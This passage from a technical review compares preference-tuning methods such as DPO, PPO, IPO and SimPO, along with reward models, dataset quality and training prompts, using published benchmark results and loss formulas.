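One of the small models, Qwen 2.5 3B, scores 63.1 on MATH, about twice the starting model's 31.2, so imitating it could explain some of the tuned model's rise to 42.6. Imitation can't explain the tuned model's 78.6 on IFEval, though, because Qwen 2.5 3B scores only 64.0 there.

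Geng and colleagues proved a simplified version of the hypothesis for a classifier that sorts points into two groups. Two inaccurate teachers label the points, and training pushes the student towards the better teacher's labels and away from the worse teacher's. On average, the student's parameters move in the direction

$$\frac{\theta_c}{\lVert\theta_c\rVert} - \frac{\theta_r}{\lVert\theta_r\rVert}$$

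where $\theta_c$ and $\theta_r$ are the parameters of the better and worse teacher, and the double bars denote length. This direction always points partly towards the correct parameters, however poor both teachers are. It also contains the teachers' own errors, but with many parameters those rarely line up with the student's. For a student that is 80% accurate and teachers that are 70% and 60% accurate, at least 90% of possible teacher pairs improve the student once there are more than 2,000 parameters. A language model is far more complicated, so the proof illustrates the mechanism without guaranteeing it.

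The method carries over flaws as well as strengths. The next table gives average scores on three tests of refusing unsafe requests and three of resisting jailbreaks (prompts that use a trick to get past a model's safety training). Higher scores are safer. The last two columns give the jailbreak scores of the models that wrote the answers.

| Preference data | Refusal | Jailbreak resistance | Chosen writer | Rejected writer |
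|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (after SFT) | 96.2 | 90.1 | – | – |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 96.3 | 74.7 | 57.6 | 71.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 96.5 | 82.0 | 80.5 | 74.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 96.1 | 89.2 | 71.1 | 66.8 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | 95.6 | 79.1 | – | – |

The dataset with the best general scores lowered jailbreak resistance by 15.4 points. Geng and colleagues suggest that the delta in this dataset favored lower resistance, since Qwen 2.5 3B is easier to jailbreak than the 1.5B model. That can't be the whole explanation, because the larger Llama model is harder to jailbreak than the smaller one, and jailbreak resistance still fell by 8.1 points with the Llama dataset. The researchers suspect that the Tülu 3 prompts, which all four datasets use, are partly responsible.

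### How the two results fit together

The two studies agree that widening the quality gap between the preferred and rejected answers stops helping after a point. Geng and colleagues built 21 datasets from every pairing of seven Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and had GPT-4o rate each model's answers from 1 to 5. Benchmark scores after tuning rose with the gap in ratings until it reached about 0.55 points, then levelled off. Most of the gaps that Pan and colleagues tested may already have been past the point where widening them helps.

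The two studies' findings on the chosen answers seem to conflict. In the study of 21 datasets, improving the chosen answers added little once the model writing them was about as strong as the model being tuned. Pan and colleagues found large gains from improving them, but mostly on AlpacaEval 2. The 21-dataset study averages scores from 11 benchmarks, including AlpacaEval 2, so a 10.7-point change on that benchmark would move the average by only about 1 point.

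Weak pairs also helped in Pan and colleagues' experiment. When low-quality answers were chosen over the worst ones, the AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 12.7 to 25.8 and TruthfulQA rose by 9.3 points. Their formula predicts that a tuned model can be right more often than the chosen answers it was trained on. Suppose beta is 1 and the reference model is right 40% of the time, while the chosen answers are right 30% of the time and the rejected ones 10%. Right answers are three times as common among the chosen as among the rejected, and the formula gives a tuned model that is right 72% of the time.

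In an earlier experiment, Ivison and colleagues also found little benefit from stronger answers. They divided the models behind UltraFeedback into strong, middle and weak groups and built 10,000 pairs from each group's answers. After DPO on Tülu 2 13B, the overall average was 57.3 with the strong group's pairs, 58.1 with the middle group's and 57.5 with the weak group's. Both answers in a pair came from the same group, so the strong group's answers were better but not necessarily further apart in quality.

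However, a difference in quality doesn't always help. Tülu-3-8B-SFT got worse when it was tuned to prefer answers from the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model over those from the 32- or 14-billion one. It became less likely to write both the chosen and the rejected answers, and Geng and colleagues suspect that it was unlearning good behaviour, since even the rejected answers were much better than its own. In later experiments by Curci and colleagues, two-model data lowered the average score for three of six models. A developer can therefore get good results without strong chosen answers, but has to test whether the difference between a particular pair of models is useful.

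### Wrong labels

A label is wrong if the answer marked as chosen is the worse one. Djuhera and colleagues looked for wrong labels by scoring both answers in every pair with FsfairX, a reward model built on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In TuluDPO, ORPO, UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2, the chosen answer received the higher score in only about 70 to 80% of pairs. The reward model agreed with the labels more often in Code-Preference-Pairs, perhaps because a bug is easier to recognise than a slightly less helpful explanation.

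They then combined the best parts of all five datasets into a mixture called UltraMix. They kept a pair only if a language model rated its prompt good or excellent and did not rate it very easy, and if FsfairX agreed with the label. They then dropped the lowest-scoring quarter of the chosen answers, or the lowest 80% in the code dataset, and removed duplicate prompts. This left 170,000 pairs. Because the result was weak on coding and instruction following, they added back 17,000 math and code pairs and 3,000 information-seeking and reasoning pairs.

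UltraMix's final 190,000 pairs are 30% fewer than in TuluDPO, the best of the original datasets, yet UltraMix beat TuluDPO on all eight models by 1.1 to 2.5 points on average. For Llama-3.1-8B, the average rose from 53.96 with TuluDPO to 56.04 with UltraMix, and GSM8K rose from 79.48 to 82.48. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the average rose from 59.56 to 62.05, and MATH rose from 43.13 to 49.55.

Removing suspect labels accounts for only part of the improvement. The version with 170,000 pairs scored 0.2 points higher than TuluDPO on Llama and 0.9 higher on Qwen, so most of the improvement came after adding the 20,000 pairs that restored the balance of tasks. A cleaner test used HelpSteer3, a newer dataset with human labels. Keeping only the pairs where FsfairX agreed with the label raised the average by 0.72 points for Llama and 0.37 for Qwen. Keeping only pairs with a large gap in reward lowered it by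 1.08 points for Llama and 0.67 for Qwen.

Where the reward model disagrees with the labels, the reward model could be wrong. Agreement of 70 to 80% is about as high as the agreement among the contractors who labeled data for InstructGPT. FsfairX also isn't fully independent, since its training data included UltraFeedback. Djuhera and colleagues checked TuluDPO and ORPO with a second reward model and found a similar spread of score differences, but two reward models can share a bias. The gains on GSM8K and HumanEval are better evidence that the filtered data are useful, because scripts score those tests and a reward model's preferences can't affect the scoring.

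Disputed labels may also have little effect on the average benchmark score. In their best dataset, Geng and colleagues labeled the larger model's answer as the better one in each pair. When GPT-4o relabeled the pairs, it agreed with 80.5% of these labels. Training on GPT-4o's labels gave an average score of 62.9, compared with 63.4 for the original labels. Individual scores differed more. For example, TruthfulQA was 62.4 with GPT-4o's labels and 57.7 with the original ones.

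### Dataset size and prompts

More pairs can raise one score and lower another. Ivison and colleagues tuned Tülu 2 13B on three large datasets and then on a random 60,908 pairs from each.

| Dataset | Pairs | Truthfulness | Coding | Reasoning | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 500,000 | 67.4 | 39.6 | 46.8 | 44.6 |
| StackExchange | 60,908 | 56.2 | 42.4 | 47.8 | 46.7 |
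| HH-RLHF | 158,530 | 65.6 | 43.6 | 46.0 | 45.4 |
| HH-RLHF | 60,908 | 60.0 | 44.2 | 47.6 | 46.6 |
| Nectar | 180,099 | 68.2 | 43.2 | 47.8 | 47.8 |
| Nectar | 60,908 | 68.1 | 39.0 | 45.8 | 48.4 |

Cutting the datasets down eliminated StackExchange's gain in truthfulness and more than half of HH-RLHF's. The model trained on Nectar lost nothing on truthfulness but dropped 4.2 points on coding. Instruction following improved slightly in all three cases. The larger datasets also gave the model more training, about eight times as many updates for StackExchange, so the truthfulness gains may come from the extra updates rather than the variety of the pairs.

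The subject of the prompts matters too. Ivison and colleagues split UltraFeedback by the source of its prompts. Among the subsets, prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT, gave the best instruction-following score (50.3), and prompts from Flan, a collection of language tasks, gave the best truthfulness score (62.4). The full dataset gave higher scores on both, at 52.8 and 69.3, but it had about three times as many pairs as each subset.

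### Scoring each aspect separately

The two versions of UltraFeedback use the same pool of answers and the same judge, so comparing them is a direct test of how to label answers. The fine-grained version averages separate scores for instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. In the comparison by Ivison and colleagues, it beat the overall-score version by 2.1 points on reasoning and by 1.7 on both truthfulness and instruction following, but scored 0.6 points lower on coding and 0.3 lower on knowledge.

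One likely reason is that averaging several ratings smooths out errors in any one of them. It also produces fewer ties, and the choice between tied answers is arbitrary. HelpSteer, which also uses separate ratings, gave almost the same overall average as HH-RLHF (58.0 against 58.1) with about a seventeenth as many pairs. Those two datasets also differ in their prompts and answers, so the UltraFeedback comparison is stronger evidence, though it covers only one dataset and one 13-billion-parameter model.

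## Same data, different algorithms

In the broadest comparison of PPO and DPO on the same preference pairs, the choice of algorithm changed a model's average score by little more than a point, but it changed some individual scores by 5 to 12 points. Later studies disagree about which algorithm is best.

### PPO and DPO on the same pairs

Ivison and colleagues tuned Tülu 2 13B with DPO and with PPO on five preference datasets. Each cell in the table gives the DPO score followed by the PPO score. A higher safety score means a safer model. The average covers the six columns before it.

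| Dataset | Knowledge | Reasoning | Coding | Truthfulness | Safety | Instruction following | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 55.3 → 55.1 | 47.8 → 47.8 | 42.4 → 46.4 | 56.2 → 54.2 | 92.0 → 92.6 | 46.7 → 47.4 | 56.7 → 57.3 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | 55.4 → 55.2 | 50.2 → 49.2 | 45.9 → 46.4 | 58.5 → 55.8 | 67.3 → 79.4 | 50.8 → 49.7 | 54.7 → 55.9 |
| HH-RLHF | 55.2 → 54.9 | 47.6 → 48.6 | 44.2 → 45.9 | 60.0 → 58.0 | 93.4 → 92.8 | 46.6 → 47.0 | 57.8 → 57.9 |
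| Nectar | 55.6 → 55.2 | 45.8 → 51.2 | 39.0 → 45.6 | 68.1 → 60.1 | 93.3 → 92.6 | 48.4 → 47.4 | 58.4 → 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback, fine-grained | 55.3 → 56.0 | 50.9 → 52.0 | 45.9 → 47.7 | 69.3 → 71.5 | 91.9 → 91.8 | 52.8 → 54.4 | 61.0 → 62.2 |
| Mean change | −0.1 | +1.3 | +2.9 | −2.5 | +2.3 | +0.1 | +0.7 |

PPO had the higher average on all five datasets. Coding was the only group of tests in which it led on every dataset. Its mean gain of 2.3 points in safety comes almost entirely from Chatbot Arena, since the safety score changed by less than a point on the other four datasets. In truthfulness, PPO trails by a mean of 2.5 points, or 1.1 if Nectar is excluded.

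PPO also made the coding score less dependent on the dataset. The score ranged from 39.0 to 45.9 with DPO and from 45.6 to 47.7 with PPO. The truthfulness score varied more with PPO, with a range of 17.3 points compared to 13.1 with DPO.

The usual explanation for PPO's lead is that it trains on answers the model writes during training. DPO's pairs are fixed before training starts, and other models often wrote them. If DPO makes a new kind of bad answer more likely, nothing in the data corrects it.

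*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with a prompt that has three possible answers. The reference model gives the first two half the time each and never gives the third. The data contain one pair, which prefers the first answer to the second. The DPO loss reaches its minimum whenever the second answer's probability is zero, so a model that gives the first answer 10% of the time and the third 90% of the time has the same loss as one that always gives the first. PPO can't produce the first of these models, because its penalty for drifting from the reference model is infinite when a model gives an answer that the reference model never gives. Real models give every answer some small probability, so the problem is milder in practice.

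Their experiments partly support the explanation. They tuned Llama 2 7B on HH-RLHF with PPO, with ordinary DPO, and with an iterative form of DPO in which the model writes new answers and a reward model labels them. On a separate reward model not used in training, ordinary DPO scored 0.611, iterative DPO 0.678 and PPO 0.718, so the iterative form closed more than half of the gap between ordinary DPO and PPO. GPT-4 preferred the PPO model's reply in 42% of comparisons with ordinary DPO, and the DPO model's reply in 30%. Against iterative DPO, the figures were 36% and 28%.

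On programming problems, DPO did worse than PPO even when it trained on fresh answers. Xu and colleagues trained Code Llama 34B, a larger model than most in this field, on competitive programming problems from the APPS collection. With five attempts at each introductory problem, the SFT model solved 38.6%, iterative DPO 34.2% and PPO 44.4%. On CodeContests, a harder collection, the SFT model solved 15.2% and PPO 22.4%, while ordinary DPO solved none and produced many meaningless snippets of code. However, PPO's reward came directly from test cases instead of from a reward model trained on preference pairs. The results are therefore better evidence of what PPO can do with reliable feedback than of how the two algorithms compare when both have only preference data.

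The same study also shows how much PPO's results can depend on its implementation. The first version scored 18.0% on the introductory problems, far below the SFT model. The researchers then rescaled the estimates of how much each token helped, used larger batches, and slowly updated the reference model toward the model being trained, which raised the score to 44.4%. On HH-RLHF, the same changes raised the reward only from 0.706 to 0.718. A poor PPO result on a hard task may therefore be specific to one implementation.

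A larger and later comparison, *RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025), put DPO ahead of PPO. It tested 17 algorithms in more than 3,500 training runs on Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. One task was to summarise Reddit posts (the TL;DR dataset), and the other used HH-RLHF. A 7-billion-parameter judge model compared each tuned model's replies to 200 prompts with those of the SFT model. PPO won 58% of comparisons on TL;DR and 59% on HH-RLHF, while DPO won 69% on both.

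PPO's lead in the earlier results is supposed to exist because it learns from the model's current answers. The DPO in this study did too, because it collected new preferences during training, which may be why the results seem to conflict. The ranking is also uncertain. Spangher and colleagues estimate that their judge was right about 70% of the time, and they tried only three values for each of three settings per algorithm. They ran no tests of knowledge or coding, where a script could have checked the answers.

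### Changing the DPO loss

Researchers have also proposed many variants of DPO that keep the fixed pairs and change the loss. Two of the best known are IPO (identity preference optimization) and SimPO (simple preference optimization). Beside DPO, their losses are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\log \rho_c - \log \rho_r]\big)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \Big(\log \rho_c - \log \rho_r - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2$$

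$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log \sigma\Big(\frac{\beta}{|y_c|}\log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_r|}\log \pi_\theta(y_r \mid x) - \gamma\Big)$$

The ratios $\rho_c$ and $\rho_r$ again compare the model being trained with the reference model. $|y_c|$ and $|y_r|$ are the answers' lengths in tokens, and $\gamma$ (gamma) is a fixed target.

The DPO loss keeps falling as the gap between the two log-ratios widens, even after the model ranks the pair correctly, so training always favors a wider gap. The IPO loss is lowest when the gap equals 1/(2β) and rises beyond that point. In the earlier DPO example, the chosen answer's log-probability rose by 2 and the rejected answer's fell by 3, which makes the gap 5. That is the IPO target when β is 0.1, so the IPO loss is zero, while the DPO loss is still 0.474. If the gap grows to 10, the DPO loss falls to 0.313 and the IPO loss rises to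 25.

SimPO drops the reference model and compares the answers' average log-probability per token. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) argue in *SimPO* that this is closer to how a model generates text, because it picks tokens by their probability without a reference model. They found that after DPO training, the chosen answer had the higher average in only about half of the training pairs. Averaging also stops the loss from favouring answers for their length.

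The target gamma sets how far ahead the chosen answer has to be. Suppose the chosen answer averages −0.6 per token and the rejected one −0.9. With beta at 2 and gamma at 0.5, the expression inside the large brackets is 2 × 0.3 − 0.5 = 0.1, and the loss is 0.644. SimPO needs less memory than DPO because it has no reference model, but nothing in its loss keeps the tuned model near its starting point. Meng and colleagues rely on a small learning rate and varied data to keep it there.

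In the SimPO paper's own tests, SimPO clearly beat DPO and IPO on two of three benchmarks. All three methods started from a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters and used UltraFeedback. On AlpacaEval 2, the win rates corrected for length were 15.1% for DPO, 11.8% for IPO and 21.5% for SimPO. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 mostly technical requests that a GPT-4 model judges, they were 10.4% for DPO, 7.5% for IPO and 16.6% for SimPO. The methods scored almost the same on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 rates each reply from 1 to 10, with 7.3 for DPO, 7.2 for IPO and 7.3 for SimPO.

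The lead shrank when other researchers tuned the settings of every method. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, compared eight direct methods, usually trying at least six values of beta and several learning rates for each. Llama 3.1 8B trained on UltraFeedback scored 19.0% on Arena-Hard with DPO, 19.1% with IPO and 21.5% with SimPO, each plus or minus about 2 points. On TL;DR summarization, 3-billion-parameter models trained with seven of the eight methods won 90% to 93% of comparisons, and the model trained with the other method won 87%.

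They did find that it mattered whether the loss was pairwise or pointwise. A pairwise loss, such as DPO, IPO or SimPO, depends only on the gap between the two answers, while a pointwise loss pushes the chosen answer up and the rejected one down separately. With the 8-billion-parameter model, the four pairwise methods scored from 19.0% to 21.5% on Arena-Hard, and the four pointwise ones from 13.5% to 17.3%. There are 70 ways to split eight methods into two groups of four, and no other split produced as large a difference between the groups on any of the main measures at that size.

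Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that pointwise losses waste some of a model's capacity by continuing to change the scores of pairs it already ranks correctly. That would matter most on tasks of medium difficulty, because the model has capacity to spare on easy tasks and neither kind of loss helps much on very hard ones. The results fit this pattern, since the two kinds of loss gave similar results on TL;DR and in most tests of the 3-billion-parameter model.

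Spangher and colleagues saw a larger difference between two pairwise losses, IPO and DPO, but it depended on the dataset. Both won 69% of comparisons on TL;DR, while on HH-RLHF DPO won 69% and IPO only 51%.

### A reversal between small and larger models

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) tested whether rankings of algorithms hold across model sizes. The study includes about 240 training runs on Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, all starting from the versions Alibaba had already tuned to follow instructions. The preference pairs came from the models' own attempts at the 7,473 GSM8K training problems.

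The table shows GSM8K scores. KTO is a DPO variant that learns from single answers marked good or bad. SGRPO is a reinforcement learning method that compares several of the model's current answers to the same problem.

| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 19.6 | 31.2 | 10.7 | 75.8 |
| SFT | 34.0 | 54.4 | 18.4 | 76.4 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 14.4 | 83.9 |
| IPO | 34.5 | 52.2 | – | 81.4 |
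| KTO | 33.8 | 51.2 | 15.3 | 80.2 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 6.9 | 85.8 |
| SGRPO | 32.5 | 58.0 | – | – |

Of these methods, SimPO came last at the three smaller sizes and first at 7 billion parameters. SFT was the best method without reinforcement learning at 1.5 billion, but it scored barely above the starting model at 7 billion. The low scores at 3 billion are mostly due to replies in the wrong format. SFT learned from GSM8K's own worked solutions, so it differs from the preference methods in data as well as algorithm.

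In a separate experiment, Li trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model with plain DPO and 19 variants, using five random seeds for each. With 19 comparisons at the usual 5% significance threshold, about one will look significant by chance, so Li divided the threshold by 19 (the Bonferroni correction). After this correction, no variant was significantly better than plain DPO, which averaged 49.8%, and only SimPO, at 38.2%, was significantly worse.

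That result doesn't prove the variants are equal. ORPO, which adds an SFT term and drops the reference model, scored 4.1 points above DPO, a difference that would have passed the ordinary threshold but missed the corrected one. Li puts the effect of changing the loss at about 1 point and states that five seeds are enough to detect a difference of that size. But an experiment that couldn't confirm an observed difference of 4.1 points had little chance of confirming a true difference of 1 point.

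The choice of method also mattered far less on tests outside the training subject. At 1.5 billion parameters, the gap between the best and worst methods was 19.3 points on GSM8K, 0.54 points on MATH, and 0.47 points on the average of three general tests, including ARC-Challenge and WinoGrande.

The tuned models scored similarly on the general tests because training on school mathematics hardly changed those scores, whichever algorithm was used. Every tuned model's average was within 0.3 points of the starting model's. The experiment can't show how the algorithms would compare on general tests after training on broad preference data. In the Tülu 2 comparison, which used broad data, switching from DPO to PPO on Nectar changed reasoning, coding and truthfulness scores by 5 to 8 points each.

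The evidence for the reversal is weaker than the size of the study suggests. At 7 billion parameters, Li used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. LoRA and full training scored within 1.6 points of each other at 3 billion, so LoRA probably didn't cause the reversal, but Li didn't confirm this with a full training run at 7 billion. SimPO leads DPO by 2 points at 7 billion, or 26 of the 1,319 test problems, and the runs don't provide a usable estimate of chance variation. The order also changes with the marking script, and DPO ranks first under a more lenient one.

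SimPO's poor results on the smaller models may be partly due to its settings. Meng and colleagues recommend a beta between 2.0 and 2.5, but Li used 0.1, with gamma at 0.5. At that beta, the chosen answer's average log-probability per token must exceed the rejected answer's by 5 to reach the target, which makes each token about 148 times as likely on average. With beta at 2, the difference needed is 0.25, or about 1.3 times as likely. Li's setting therefore kept pushing the model hard to widen the gap on pairs it already ranked correctly. The setting can't be the whole explanation, because SimPO got the highest score at 7 billion parameters with the same one.

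Gorbatovski and colleagues did not reproduce SimPO's win when they tuned the settings for each method. After SFT, they trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 base model on mathematical pairs. DPO scored 83.0% on GSM8K, IPO 82.4% and SimPO 78.9%. With the 14-billion-parameter model, the scores were 87.3%, 86.6% and 85.9%. The starting models, training problems and sampling all differed from Li's, so neither study refutes the other. Together they show that SimPO is not reliably the best method from 7 billion parameters up, even within one model family and on one benchmark.

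Advice to developers is also mixed. Li generally recommends plain DPO over its variants, but recommends SimPO for models of 7 billion parameters or more trained with LoRA. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a theoretical comparison of these methods, recommends SimPO as the default for most users. It recommends PPO only when the preference data cover too little, partly because training with PPO takes 4 to 8 times the resources. The tuned results above give little support for choosing SimPO over DPO without testing both.

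### Whether data matter more than the algorithm

Many researchers hold that data matters more than the algorithm. Lambert, one of Ivison's co-authors, writes in his textbook that the algorithm is "far less important than the initial model and the data used". In his Interconnects newsletter post *RLHF roundup*, he supports this with three successive gains from the Tülu 2 experiments. DPO on HH-RLHF raised the overall average by 1.3 points over the SFT model. Switching to UltraFeedback added another 2.9 points, and switching from DPO to PPO on the same data added 1.2.

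*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* states the contrast more strongly, as an 8% improvement from better data against 2.5% from PPO. Both figures come from Ivison and colleagues, but they aren't directly comparable because they describe different tests. The 8% is the largest gain from good data in instruction following and truthfulness, and the 2.5% is PPO's largest gain in mathematics.

The table of DPO and PPO scores allows a fairer comparison, because four of its datasets have the same number of pairs. With DPO, the model's average score ranged from 56.7 to 61.0 across those four datasets, a difference of 4.3 points. Switching between DPO and PPO on the same dataset changed the average by at most 1.2 points. The data therefore did matter more than the algorithm for that 13-billion-parameter model's average score.

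The claim is much weaker for individual scores. Across the same four datasets, the coding score under DPO varied by 6.9 points, and switching from DPO to PPO on Nectar alone raised it by 6.6 points. A developer with a model trained on Nectar could therefore have improved its coding score almost as much by changing the algorithm as by finding better data. Switching to PPO would also have lowered the truthfulness score by 8 points, a drop that isn't visible in the average.

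Whether data or algorithms seem to matter more also depends on which alternatives a study includes. One very poor dataset or algorithm in a comparison will make that factor look decisive. In Li's experiments with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, SGRPO scored 58.0% on GSM8K, while another reinforcement learning method, CISPO, broke down and scored 5.2%. Li recommends investing in better data instead of new loss functions, but the study's ranking of what matters (model size first, the loss function last) doesn't include data.

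PPO's results may not carry over to other models either. Interconnects reported that early attempts to use PPO on base models other than Llama 2 had been less successful. The 0.7-point gain could therefore be smaller on other models, which would strengthen the case that data matters more than the algorithm. It could also grow with a better implementation, as it did for Xu and colleagues.

The effect of the data also depends on the algorithm. Pan and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which DPO was more sensitive than PPO to the quality of the preference data, and its performance dropped more when that data came from a different source than the model's training data. The coding scores in the Tülu 2 comparison fit this pattern, but the truthfulness scores do not, because they varied more under PPO.

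The effects of data and algorithm can't be fully separated, even in principle, because PPO trains on the model's own new answers and so changes the data too. Iterative DPO also trains on new answers but keeps the DPO loss, and on HH-RLHF it recovered more than half of PPO's advantage over standard DPO. That gain could be credited to either the data or the algorithm, depending largely on how the two are defined.

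## Reward models, training prompts and settings

A developer using PPO has to choose a reward model and a set of training prompts as well as the preference pairs. PPO and DPO also have settings such as beta, the learning rate and the length of training. Some of these choices can change benchmark scores as much as changing the dataset does.

### Reward models

Ivison and colleagues trained four reward models, two with 13 billion parameters and two with 70 billion, and used each one to tune Tülu 2 13B with PPO. At each size, they trained one reward model on UltraFeedback alone and the other on about 260,000 pairs from UltraFeedback and five other datasets, including PRM800k for mathematics.

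They also tested the reward models directly, using RewardBench and best-of-N sampling. RewardBench consists of answer pairs, and a reward model gets a pair right if it scores the better answer higher. In best-of-N sampling, the SFT model writes N answers to each prompt (here, 16) and the reward model picks one. The SFT model alone scored 46.0 on GSM8K.

| Reward model | RewardBench | GSM8K, best of 16 | GSM8K after PPO | AlpacaEval 2 after PPO | Average after PPO |
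|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 60.5 | 53.0 | 26.1 | 62.2 |
| 13B, mixture | 79.8 | 60.5 | 51.0 | 25.7 | 61.6 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | 67.0 | 58.0 | 26.7 | 62.8 |
| 70B, mixture | 73.9 | 67.5 | 51.5 | 31.6 | 61.8 |

With UltraFeedback, the larger reward model raised GSM8K by 5 points but the overall average by only 0.6. Chance could explain the gain in the average, because two PPO runs with the 13B reward model and the same setup averaged 62.2 and 61.7. The gain in mathematics is more believable, since it also appeared on other models. On Llama 3 8B, replacing an 8B reward model with the 70B one raised reasoning from 57.0 to 60.8. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on NVIDIA's reasoning models, a 72B reward model gave about 3% higher accuracy than a 7B one on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, while coding scores differed by less than 1%.

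Training the reward model on the larger data mixture lowered the average score at both reward model sizes. With the 70B reward model, it lowered GSM8K by 6.5 points, even though the mixture added mathematics data.

### Why a better reward model can produce a worse model

The 13B reward model trained on the mixture had the highest RewardBench score but produced the tuned model with the lowest average. RewardBench and best-of-N sampling measure how well a reward model ranks existing answers. PPO changes the answers the model gives, so it can also lead the model towards answers the reward model overrates. The two 70B reward models were almost equally good at picking GSM8K answers from a set of 16, yet the models trained with them differed by 6.5 points.

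*R-Align* (2026) describes a more extreme case, in which two reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, had similar scores on three reward-model benchmarks. Researchers used each to train the same 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and the reward rose steadily in both runs. The trained model's average benchmark score kept improving with Qwen3-14B but collapsed with RRM-32B, so a rising reward does not prove that the model is improving. In the *Nemotron-Cascade* experiments, the 7B reward model raised scores mainly by making answers longer, while the 72B one kept their length stable.

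In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) report the largest test of reward-model benchmarks. For most questions in their benchmark, a reward model must pick the one correct answer out of four. Across 113 reward models, benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with results from best-of-16 sampling. They then ran PPO on Tülu 3 8B with 17 of the reward models. Very weak reward models gave poor results, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark produced similarly good models, about level with DPO.

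Some of the highest-scoring reward models did much worse than this because they didn't match the model being trained. PPO results dropped sharply when the reward model started from Llama 3.1 Instruct instead of a Tülu model, or when it was trained on different prompts from those used in PPO. Malik and colleagues advise developers to train their own reward model with the recipe of a good one instead of using the finished model. They also cite earlier work showing that a reward model that ranks every answer correctly but gives them all nearly the same score leaves PPO with little to learn from.

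Alibaba's *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) similarly warns that current reward-model benchmarks don't accurately predict how well a model trained with the reward model will perform.

### Training prompts

PPO prompts need no answers or labels, so a developer can easily choose ones that resemble a particular test. Ivison and colleagues raised Tülu 2's GSM8K score from 46 to 62 using a 70B reward model and prompts from GSM8K's training set. The 13B reward model trained on UltraFeedback gave worse results with mathematics prompts than with UltraFeedback prompts, probably because it scored responses to unfamiliar prompts less reliably.

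They also tried to improve mathematics and coding without giving up general ability. They added about 20,000 prompts on each subject to the UltraFeedback prompts, then randomly cut the pool back to 60,908. This had little effect on Tülu 2 13B. Its average score fell by 0.3 to 0.7 points, depending on the reward model, and its GSM8K score moved by at most 1.5 points in either direction.

The same change sharply lowered the Llama 3 8B version's scores. Both runs used the 70B UltraFeedback reward model.

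| Prompts | Reasoning | Coding | Truthfulness | Instruction following | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (after SFT) | 58.6 | 56.4 | 59.2 | 42.6 | 61.3 |
| UltraFeedback | 60.8 | 55.0 | 72.8 | 55.8 | 65.8 |
| Mixed | 40.6 | 48.2 | 62.4 | 53.0 | 58.9 |

The mixed prompts included extra mathematics, yet the reasoning score fell by 20.2 points, and the average fell below its level before PPO. The cause is unclear. The run reused settings chosen for the Llama 2 version, and PPO sometimes collapsed in pilot runs, so this may be one unstable run rather than a typical effect of the prompts. Either way, prompts that do no harm to one model's scores may still lower another's.

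Prompt choice also mattered for a much larger model. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Amazon trained a model with 106 billion parameters, of which 12 billion are active at a time. In the final stage, the model answered prompts from a public preference dataset, and an 8-billion-parameter reward model scored the answers. This stage did not use the dataset's own answers or labels.

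Chang and colleagues found that unfiltered prompts from HH-RLHF noticeably harmed coding and instruction following. With HelpSteer3 prompts, the reward rose slowly while scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse, and they concluded that the reward model couldn't reliably score such varied and complex requests. They settled on 75,815 HH-RLHF prompts after removing about a third of the original set, whose answers were missing, empty or otherwise defective. In the final run, Arena-Hard scores rose by 6.0 points on hard prompts and 14.4 on creative writing, while the other benchmarks they monitored changed by at most 1.3. They give no scores for the rejected prompt sets, so the size of the harm is unknown.

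The mode in which a model answers training prompts can also affect its scores. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) can reason at length before replying or reply directly. Using both modes in this stage of training slightly raised some benchmark scores but significantly worsened instruction following, so the developers trained only in the reasoning mode.

### Beta and the learning rate

The learning rate sets the size of each update. If it is too low, the model changes little during training, and if it is too high, the model can overshoot and lose abilities it had before.

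Beta is harder to set because in DPO it affects the size of the updates as well as the tie to the reference model. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, shows this from the formula for how hard one pair pulls on the model:

$$\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta), \qquad \Delta = \log\rho_c - \log\rho_r$$

As before, $\rho_c$ and $\rho_r$ compare the model's probabilities for the chosen and rejected answers with those of the reference model. At the start of training $\Delta$ is 0, so the pull is β/2. Halving beta therefore halves the first updates. If training effectively stops once the pull drops below some small threshold $\tau$, the gap it reaches is

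$$\Delta = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\Big(\frac{\beta}{\tau} - 1\Big)$$

In Kruzhilov's experiments, $\tau$ was about 0.0006. With beta at 0.001, the initial pull is only 0.0005, which is below $\tau$, so the model never starts moving. The formula gives a gap of about 424 for a beta of 0.002, 275 for 0.01 and 51 for 0.1, so the model moves furthest at an intermediate beta. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model behaved similarly. It barely moved at the lowest beta, and its drift per token was 0.83 at 0.002 and 0.54 at 0.01.

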